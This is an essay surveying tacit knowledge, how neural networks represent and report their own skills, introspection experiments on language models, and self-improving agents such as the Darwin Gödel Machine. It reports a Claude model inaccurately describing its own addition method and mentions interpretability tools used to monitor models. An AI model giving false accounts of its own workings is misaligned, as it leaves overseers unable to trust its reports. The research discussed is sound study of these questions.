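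Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a rule for telling the sexes apart. Biederman had studied a published set of pictures on and off for almost two decades without finding one. The researchers then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

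They tested the rule on 36 students and staff with no experience of chicks, using 18 pictures that included many rare and difficult types. Half of these novices then spent about a minute reading a page that explained where to look and what shape to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Novices who took the test twice without instruction did slightly worse the second time. Five professional sexers averaged 72 per cent. The instructed novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals, with a correlation of 0.82, up from 0.21 before instruction.

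The minute of instruction did not make the novices professionals. They judged pictures, while professionals handle live chicks and can squeeze the bump to see how its shape changes. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the instructed novices' accuracy was 89.8 per cent. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right more than 97.2 per cent of the time to earn anything. At 89.8 per cent, a sexer would have lost about $2.67 on every 100 chicks.

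The professionals estimated they had reached 95 per cent accuracy in two or three months, but many had needed years to learn the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers probably recognise these by matching them to remembered examples, because the simple difference in shape isn't apparent in them. The rule therefore covered much of the skill, but perhaps not the part that made someone employable. The part it covered looks like Collins's relational tacit knowledge, because a diagram of the difference fits easily on a page, yet none of the professionals remembered seeing one.

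### What tutors left out

Language models can now look for such rules in records of ordinary work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and produced a three-step guide to handling a pupil's mistake: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 conversations that ended in a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply. It produced a guide with eight steps.

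They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave different groups different guides, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. People with no guide scored an estimated 0.84 points below expert tutors. Those with the interview guide scored 0.43 points below, and those with the guide from the conversations scored about the same as the experts.

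Most of the advantage over the interview guide was in caring. The guide from the conversations has separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement. The interview guide includes encouragement only as one option in a long list. As with the soybean rules, the experts had mentioned something relevant but hadn't made clear how much it mattered.

Praising a pupil's effort is already well-known advice, though. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general teaching tips from two university websites worked about as well overall as the guide it had extracted. But the guide produced more useful replies, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, which is better evidence that the model had learned something about teaching maths from the conversations.

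The scores also measure something other than the experts' skill. With the extracted guide, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own, but a guide that only recovered the experts' skill should have raised the model no higher than their level. Experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies much as GPT-4o did (a correlation of 0.71), so the preference wasn't unique to GPT-4o. The study didn't test whether pupils learned more.

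### How much of taste fits into criteria

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement remains after a thorough search for criteria. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including readers' votes on stories, conferences' decisions on papers and programmers' decisions on changes to code. For each of 42 tasks, they trained models to predict the judgements from different information:

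- The verifiable model uses only the results of programs that check the text, such as whether a change to code makes a failing test pass.
- The articulated model also uses a language model's ratings of criteria stated in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles.
- The full model learns from the texts and judgements directly, so it can use patterns that nobody has named.

The researchers score each model by how often it ranks a preferred text above one that people didn't prefer. Guessing scores 0.5. For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the articulated model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore account for this share of what the full model can predict:

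(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57, or 57 per cent

The other 43 per cent is the articulability gap. Its size depends on how thoroughly the researchers remove patterns that predict votes but are unrelated to quality, such as traces of when someone posted a story. They estimate that removing all these patterns would lower the full model's score to about 0.73. The criteria's score levels off at 0.668, so their share would rise to about 73 per cent.

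In coding, maths, law and journalism, stated criteria account for at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference. In humour, fiction and peer review, they account for 61 to 85 per cent. The unexplained gap tends to be larger where more people take part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Lists of the best stories, which a few experts choose, show no gap.

Spangher and colleagues may have missed some criteria. They searched until new ones stopped helping, then estimated the value of the rest with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the last round of searching raised the score by 0.002, and 5 per cent of the criteria it proposed were new, the estimated remaining gain would be 0.002 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0001. This assumes that criteria found later are generally worth less than those found earlier. No expert in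 any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and the researchers accept that an expert's criteria might capture more. They don't call the gap tacit knowledge, because they have ruled out only some of the other explanations.

Two people who read texts with large gaps could often name shared features, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but using these observations closed very little of the gap. A criterion such as "novel" is useful only to a reader who can recognise novelty, just as Stuart Dreyfus's maxim about a straining engine helps only a driver who knows the sound.

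The same is true of many criteria that did work. A language model needs considerable skill to judge whether a story reads aloud well, and the criterion doesn't describe that skill. A symbolic program of the older kind lacks it, so the relevant figure for such a program is the share that checking programs capture, which varies from 13 to 80 per cent across the tasks.

The gap also matters when developers use criteria to train a model. They often use a reward model, which scores a system's outputs so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. Spangher and colleagues tested how often the full and articulated models chose the same text from a group as people had. The full model did so more often in 13 of 16 tasks. Its lead was 17 percentage points for research papers' citations and 6 points for votes on stories.

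They also had both models rank pools of mostly machine-written texts. The full model's top-ranked texts averaged about the 70th percentile in the articulated model's ranking, while the articulated model's top-ranked texts reached only about the 60th percentile in the full model's. The articulated model ranked stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model ranked them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. The researchers haven't yet trained a system on either model's scores. If these preferences carried over to training, a system that improved itself against a list of criteria would get better at dialogue and payoff but might get worse at rhythm.

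### Teaching grandmasters without a rule

People can also pass on a skill without stating it. Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ways of playing and seemed to be missing from human games. They kept those that another program could learn from example positions.

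Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions, though nobody had given them a rule in words. Four players are too few to show how much they learned or how long the improvement would last. Anyone who wanted to write the new skill into a chess program's rules would still have to work out what the grandmasters had learned.

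### Where the rules stop working

As with PUFF, rules can predict an expert's choices without being how the expert makes them. One of the learned soybean rules gives two ways to recognise purple seed stain. The shorter one requires only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and doesn't include the colour purple. It may distinguish the 17 diseases well, but if a new disease turned seeds green and left the leaves healthy, the rule would classify it as purple seed stain, a mistake a pathologist would spot at once.

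Learned rules can also reflect accidents in the records. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule specified normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule specified normal or low. Edwards found that the public data fitted the learned rule, but another data set from Michalski fitted the pathologists' rule. She couldn't determine which was right.

Copying a pilot is harder still, because each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) used logs from a flight simulator to build an autopilot, an approach known as behavioural cloning. The simulator records each control action along with the state of the aircraft at that moment (UNSW, *Learning to Fly (Behavioural Cloning)*). A learning program turns these records into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. The autopilot then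 has to fly the same strictly defined flight plan as the pilot.

These clones tended to fail when conditions changed. Suppose a pilot always begins a turn at about the same height and speed. The tree may learn to turn at that height and speed without learning that the pilot was trying to line up with a runway. If wind pushes the aircraft off course, the tree will still turn at the usual point. The aircraft then moves further from the situations recorded in the logs, and a good pilot's logs contain few examples of recovering from such an error.

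In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut addressed this by having their system learn the pilot's goals separately from the skill of using the controls to reach them. The system could reuse what it had learned on a flight path that included new manoeuvres. They describe the resulting clones as robust, reusable and readable, and say these qualities remedy the limitations of earlier clones. The improvement came about because researchers, not the learning program, realised that the older rules had left out what the pilot was trying to do.

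### Dreyfus's likely reply

Dreyfus would probably say that none of these rules captures expertise. They summarise an expert's past decisions in terms that somebody else chose, and they work only while new cases resemble the old ones. An expert can also tell when a case is unusual. Dreyfus could cite the chick study as support, since the Dreyfuses thought the way to improve a skill was to help learners notice what is relevant and then let them learn from experience. The instructions told novices where to look, but professionals still needed years to learn the rare types.

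A program can use such summaries whether or not the expert thinks that way. The objection about unusual cases is stronger, and both the pilots' clones and the rule for purple seed stain support it. But experts have trouble with unfamiliar conditions too. The professional chick sexers were nearly always right at work, but their accuracy fell to 72 per cent when they had to use photographs, though rare types accounted for about half of the drop. Learned rules can also improve as new cases come in, as long as the descriptors still cover what matters.

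For a reflective program, a harder problem is connecting an extracted rule to the skill it describes. Suppose the driving program's records include the bend of the road, and a learning routine analyzes how the snapshots make the car brake. It might produce the rule "IF the curve tightens, THEN brake early." The metalevel can now describe a skill that it couldn't describe before. But if the snapshots still control the brakes, the rule isn't causally connected to the braking, and editing it won't change how the car drives. If the rule controlled the brakes instead, the program could edit its braking deliberately, but it would lose whatever the snapshots captured that the rule left out, such as how to handle a curve that tightens under wet leaves.

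## Skill in neural networks and what a network can report about it

Almost nothing in a neural network is stated explicitly. Its skill lies in its weights, which are set by training rather than written by a person, and a large language model has billions of them. But a language model can answer questions about how it works, which Samuel's checkers program could not. If those answers accurately describe the model's skill, they might serve as the self-representation that the five-step argument requires.

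### How training changes a weight

A network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer of weights. The smallest possible network has a single weight, *w*. Suppose it decides how hard a car should brake:

braking = *w* × bend

A good driver brakes at 6 on a bend of 2. If *w* starts at 1, the network brakes at 2, which is 4 too low. Training squares this difference to get an error of 16. It then uses calculus to find the slope, which is how fast the error would change if *w* rose a little:

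slope = 2 × bend × (braking − target) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16

The slope is negative, so raising *w* reduces the error. Training moves *w* in that direction by a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05:

new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The network now brakes at 3.6, and the error has fallen to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28, and further steps bring it close to 3.

The calculation uses only the bend, the network's braking and the driver's braking, not a statement that sharper bends need harder braking. With one weight, you could still read a rule off the result, such as braking at three times the bend. But if the network multiplies the bend by two weights in a row, weights of 1 and 3 produce the same braking as 2 and 1.5, so you can't read the rule off either weight alone.

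A language model learns the same way, by predicting the next word of a text. If the next word is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, a common measure of the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. A small change to all the weights might raise the probability to 0.25 and lower the error to about 1.39. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

This removes two of the obstacles that earlier programs faced. Samuel's program could not add to its list of features, but in a network the outputs of the early layers act as features for the later ones, and training changes them too. The chess metarule had to try changes to its scoring numbers one at a time, whereas calculus gives the slopes for all the weights at once. Training can adjust every weight without a description of what it contributes, and lacking that description slows training much less than it slows blind tinkering.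 Training still can't find a feature if the inputs contain no information about it.

### The Dreyfuses' hopes and doubts

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, welcomed networks because a programmer no longer needed a theory of a skill, only a procedure by which the computer could acquire it. They wrote that their own model of skill had "cried out for connectionist implementation", connectionism being the neural-network approach. They compared four accounts of how experts work:

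| Account | What happens in the expert | The Dreyfuses' view |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden theory | The expert reasons unconsciously from a theory of the field | Implausible, because experts are fast and can't report a theory, and networks manage without one |
| Trained responses | Success and failure change the brain directly, and no theory of the field describes the result | Doesn't explain why experts with different experience agree about new cases |
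| Stored cases | The expert remembers tens of thousands of situations and uses the most similar ones | Doesn't say what counts as similar, and brains don't seem to store experiences separately |
| Theory, then experience | The beginner learns a theory, and experience then reshapes the brain until the theory is no longer recognisable there | Their own account |

Their doubt about trained responses also applied to networks. A network has so many weights that even tens of thousands of examples don't determine them all, so two networks can give the same outputs on every training example and completely different outputs on new ones.

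A network with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose the driving network adds one weight times the bend to another times the darkness, and its builder filmed tight curves only at night. In every example both inputs are 1 and the right braking is 3. Any two weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, training always changes both weights by the same amount, so the result depends on where they started:

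| Starting weights (bend, darkness) | Trained weights | Braking on a tight curve in daylight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |

The Dreyfuses told a story, which they called a legend, about an army network that learned to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It did well on photographs from the original set that it had not seen before, but failed on a new set. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows.

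They thought people avoid this problem because beginners in a field learn similar concepts, which affect their brains in similar ways. A network would therefore need something like a beginner's conceptual understanding before it learned from experience, and nobody knew how to build that. They saw no theoretical reason why networks should fail at chess, but they called the practical problems immense.

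AlphaZero's success has since resolved the doubt about chess, because it became stronger than any human without first being taught chess concepts. Language models have resolved much of the doubt about agreement. Models that start from different random weights usually give similar answers to ordinary questions, including questions that appear in none of their training texts. The Dreyfuses could reply that these models agree because they learn from much the same human writing. But nobody has to teach the models theory before they learn from experience.

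More data makes accidental cues like the one in the tank story rarer, but a network can still rely on any cue that fits all its examples.

### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models are useful because of abilities that readable rules can't capture. In outline, the argument is:

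1. Suppose a set of human-readable rules completely described what a language model does.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't express.

"Expert system" means different things in steps 2 and 3. In step 2 it covers every possible set of readable rules, but the history in step 3 is about programs whose rules mostly came from interviews with experts, a small sample of the possible ones. A learning program wrote rules for diagnosing soybean diseases that were more accurate than the pathologists' own, so readable rules are not limited to what experts can state in interviews.

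Step 4 is also too strong. Even if no set of rules covers everything a model does, some of its valuable abilities may still have an explanation. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes earlier research by Quirke and Barez, who worked out how a small network adds five-digit numbers. They showed that it fails on sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through every column. Their network is tiny compared with a language model, but the ability they explained is a useful one.

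Cheng argues that rules fail because the variables in a skill depend continuously on each other. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has just used. Cheng concludes that such a skill is impossible in principle to write down, and rejects Collins's view that a cyclist's obstacle is simply not being able to calculate fast enough.

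But Polanyi's formula for cycling relates three continuous quantities, speed, lean and the radius of the curve, in a single line. A language model on a digital computer is a finite list of numbers and discrete steps. Nobody can read that list as an explanation because it is far too long, and Cheng rejects this kind of account, which appeals to sheer quantity.

Cheng also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't fully explain itself. The theorem limits what certain formal systems can prove. A program can still contain a description of itself, as Smith's 3-Lisp does.

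Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. An explanation short enough to read will therefore probably be incomplete, but it could still cover much of what makes the model useful.

### Knowledge that never reaches the network

Cheng holds that the part of expertise that can't be put into words is in a network's weights. Harry Collins, who divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, thinks an important part never gets into the network. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. It uses a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they had ignored a "fringe science" paper about gravitational waves.

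As Chuma and colleagues summarise the argument, scientists use collective tacit knowledge to decide which papers to take seriously. This knowledge forms in conversations within small, closed groups of experts, which language models can't currently access. Collins and Thorne attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people writing down and formalising what they used to say, so the intelligence is still the people's.

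If they are right about the physicists, the obstacle is the data, not the method of training. A model can't learn a judgement from texts that contain no evidence of it, just as the snapshot routine couldn't learn about the road from a camera pointed at the dashboard. A model could perhaps learn the judgement if physicists recorded their conversations and trained it on them, although it would still have to keep up as the group's views changed.

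Their claim about where the intelligence lies is harder to accept. Chuma and colleagues report a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that somebody found with the Fable AI model in July 2026. A brief calculation verifies it. People could not have supplied this result by writing down what they already said to each other, because nobody knew it. But the mathematician Terence Tao said that the construction, presented in this way, looks like a "massive miracle", and wrote his own explanation to make sense of it. The model produced a correct result without the shared understanding that usually develops around one.

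### Adding one way and explaining another

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a Claude model could add two numbers but wrongly described how it did so. Researchers traced the model's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One path used the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer had to end in 5, and together the two paths gave 95.

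When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. If the two paths each handle many sums, they fit the causal account of tacit knowledge that Budding takes from Davies.

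The false description would be a poor guide to self-improvement. Suppose the approximate path sometimes came out too low, so that the model answered 85 instead of 95. A metalevel that relied on the description would look for the fault in a carrying step that doesn't exist. The model could avoid the mistake by writing out the sum in columns, but it would then be using a different method, and the approximate path would still be faulty.

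In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model's policy, meaning what it will do, and its mechanism, meaning how it does it. A model may know the first without knowing the second. In one test, a model had to predict a particular word of its own answer, such as the fifth, without writing the answer out first. Over the whole set of tests, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues did not test knowledge of mechanism, which they describe as very limited even in large models.

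### Detecting a planted concept

A model's reports about itself are hard to check because it was trained on a lot of human writing about introspection and can imitate it. Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports changed too. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity when it received a request such as "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. In a different conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one.

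A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

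Failures were much more common. After Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested awareness of the injected concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a self-report can be sensitive to internal activity and still be wrong. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional.

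In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open-weights model. They found that some internal features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress others that normally produce the answer "No". Naming the concept depends largely on different mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect a disturbance without being able to identify it.

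A model needs more than training on text prediction to detect injections. Before further training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 42 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability appeared only after training that contrasted preferred replies with rejected ones. Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

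### The reality check

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel questioned whether such models detect interference with their own activity or just notice that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's basic result had held for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which detected a fair number of injected thoughts with few false alarms. But both models also often classified the new prompts as injected thoughts.

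The researchers then had the models choose among an altered prompt, altered activity and no interference. Llama performed near chance and usually chose altered activity. Qwen usually chose no interference. The Claude models in Lindsey's study might do better, but Singh and colleagues couldn't test them because people outside Anthropic can't alter the models' activity.

They also re-examined a test of whether models can tell how strongly their internal states favour a known fact over a false claim in the prompt. The prompt might, for example, contain evidence that Rome is the capital of France. The original researchers had sorted the internal states into three groups and asked each model to predict the group. On one version of the test, Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48 per cent. A simple classifier given only the models' initial encodings of two names, such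 as France and Rome, scored 50 and 57 per cent. As with the weather and the tanks, the inputs carried information about the labels, even though the labels came from the models' internal states.

Singh and colleagues compare introspection with reflection in programming languages. Every language model uses its internal activity, as every program uses the values in its memory, but the dispute is over whether the model also represents that activity as its own. A simple alarm that produced the words "my activations were altered" whenever the activity was unusually strong could be accurate without representing that activity as the model's own.

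An alarm like that would still be useful for self-improvement. The driving program's record of skids doesn't represent the program's inner workings either, yet Metarule B can act on it. Confusing prompts with injections is a more serious problem, because a model that misclassifies a strange prompt as an internal fault may try to repair something that works.

### Reporting what training put there

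The best evidence that a model can describe an unstated skill comes from an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each choosing something like a flat or a fridge. They gave each person random preference weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes of the item. For a flat, the preference weights might be 80 for daylight and −30 for distance from a station. The models saw 5,000 examples of choices but never the preference weights.

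In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how much importance they gave each attribute. The models' answers correlated with the importance they actually gave the attributes at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Models without the training could not guess these values (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense doesn't explain the trained models' accuracy. When the researchers trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations on new kinds of choice rose to about 0.75.

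These models could partly state something that nobody had stated to them. Step 3 of the argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to symbolic systems. In a network, the same training that produces an unstated skill can also enable the network to partly describe it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored a fact about their preferences instead of observing themselves choose. That affects whether the result counts as introspection, but an accurate stored fact can still guide an improvement.

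Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and trained models to describe their internals. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint, and trained a copy of Qwen to predict the result. In another, the copy predicted what would happen if they replaced part of Qwen's internal activity with activity from a different sentence. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to make the same predictions about Qwen.

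| Model making the prediction | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, after training | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama, after training | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, without training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen rarely predicted that a hint would affect its answer, although the researchers had arranged for hints to do so in about half the cases. After training, Qwen was better than Llama at describing Qwen. But this advantage may come from being similar to the model described rather than from being the same model. When the researchers trained models to say what activates particular internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3.

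The training also took its correct answers from other people's tools. The copy learned to reproduce the results of experiments that researchers had run on the original, and it could repeat the tools' mistakes. The training did not test whether the copy could explain how a whole skill works.

### How much of a network anyone can put into words

People with full access to a network's internals also have trouble describing it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. That has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already uses such translations to monitor its models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*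 had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

One translation tool identifies the concepts a model is using partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it was better at finding the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. When a model adds 36 and 59, a perfect tool of this kind might show "about 92" and "ends in 5", but it would not by itself show which weights produced them.

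As models improve, their written reasoning may also cover less of what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### What a network could do with its self-description

Maes's definition requires a reflective system and its description of itself to affect each other. The experiments with injected concepts and random preferences show that a network's internal state can affect its descriptions of itself. There is much less evidence that changing the description changes the skill. A model that wrote "I add by carrying" a thousand times would still add 36 and 59 through the same two paths unless somebody trained it on that text.

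Instructions do have some effect on internal activity. In another experiment by Lindsey, models were told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, and their internal pattern for aquariums grew stronger. It also rose above its usual level, though by less, when they were told not to think about aquariums. Li and colleagues suggest training models to behave as their explanations say they do, which would supply the missing connection between explanation and behavior, but they haven't tried it.

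So a trained network has a usable but patchy representation of itself. It covers some of the network's preferences and likely responses, and occasionally what the network is processing at the moment. It contains little reliable information about how the weights produce a skill.

That can be enough to choose what to learn next. Suppose the driving network reported that darkness strongly affects its braking. Its builder, or an agent that edits itself, could test the report by filming tight curves in daylight, then add the film to the training examples. Training would push the weight for the bend towards 3 and the weight for darkness towards 0, even though the report included neither number.

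## Self-improvement through text, code and weights

An agent built on a language model has two parts, the model and its harness. The harness is everything around the model, such as its instructions, its notes, the tools it can call and the code that connects them. The model can read all of this and, if its developers allow it, rewrite it. Most of the agent's skill, however, is in the model's weights, which training can change but the model can't read as a description of anything. If the five-step argument held for such an agent, the agent could improve its harness but not the skill in its weights.

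### Proving that a change will help

The strictest design for a self-improving program predates these agents. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that people write in advance. These describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the initial code is, what people know about the surroundings, and how to measure success. One sample axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input reads "11". The searcher tries candidate rewrites until it can prove this about one of them:

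expected success after making this rewrite now > expected success after leaving the code as it is

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues searching, so a rewrite passes only if it's not worth waiting for a better one. The machine can apply the same test to rewrites of its proof searcher, and even of its measure of success if the new measure is better according to the old one. Unlike the systems Maes described, it has no kernel of software that it can't modify.

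Schmidhuber concedes that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, because its axioms are too weak or the proof would take too long. Suppose the driving program were a Gödel machine, and raising the braking numbers for certain snapshots would stop it skidding on tightening curves. To make that change, it would need axioms connecting camera images with tyre grip, which nobody could write.

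This is the purest case of self-improvement limited to what a program can state. But the machine only has to state the benefit of a change, not describe the skill that results. If its axioms were strong enough to prove that storing snapshots and adjusting them after skids would improve its performance on average, it could install the snapshot routine. It would then learn a skill that none of its axioms described. Similarly, one of Schmidhuber's own examples is a machine that rewrites its problem solver to run experiments because the results are expected to be useful, whatever they turn out to be.

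Schmidhuber had earlier built programs that tested changes to themselves and undid those that didn't lead to faster reward. He thought the Gödel machine was much more powerful in theory, because testing a change can't show that it is the best one available. Later researchers mostly went back to testing changes.

### Testing whether it helped

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that proving a change beneficial is usually impossible in practice. Giving a coding agent a tool for running tests sounds helpful, for instance, but the tool may confuse it. Their system makes the change and then measures what happens. It began with a single agent, consisting of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round has five steps:

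1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts a small set of coding tasks, and a larger set if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

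After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system made the sort of changes a human engineer might make. It rewrote its editing tool to show selected lines instead of whole files, and had the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best result.

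The model's weights stayed the same, so the agent got better at using a fixed skill. The improvements also worked with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting code solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what drove the gains. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one bad change made further progress difficult. The full system's best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their parents. If the system had kept only improvements, it would have discarded those ancestors.

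Eurisko could edit its own code too, but mostly introduced bugs. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably does better because its language model has learned from an enormous amount of code what an edit tends to do, and can detect dependencies between distant lines. If so, the system improves the explicit part of its competence, its code, by using a skill that nobody has written down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model's abilities also limit how far the system can improve.

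The original system couldn't change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes and works on tasks other than coding. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools during a task.

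*Self-Harness* (2026) reports a more cautious version, in which a model can edit only certain parts of its harness. The method improved results for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The paper concludes that a system should accept a change based on evidence from its behaviour, not just because the model that proposed it gave a plausible reason. Reasoning only suggests changes in these systems, whereas in the Gödel machine it decides which ones to make.

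### Learning by writing advice

An agent can also improve by rewriting its instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to read records of a system's attempts, including feedback such as a compiler's error messages, and revise the system's instructions. It keeps the new instructions if they score better than the old ones on the same examples. It chooses the next version to revise from those that do best on at least one training question, so a useful lesson can survive in instructions that are mediocre overall.

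One of the systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original instructions for the second search told the model, in a single line, to produce a query. GEPA expanded them into detailed advice. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Feigenbaum's engineers wanted rules like this from experts, but here a model wrote them after studying the system's attempts.

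Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights so that the better of several attempts becomes more likely. They used the model Qwen3 8B and six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After GRPO | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
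| Average of all six | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

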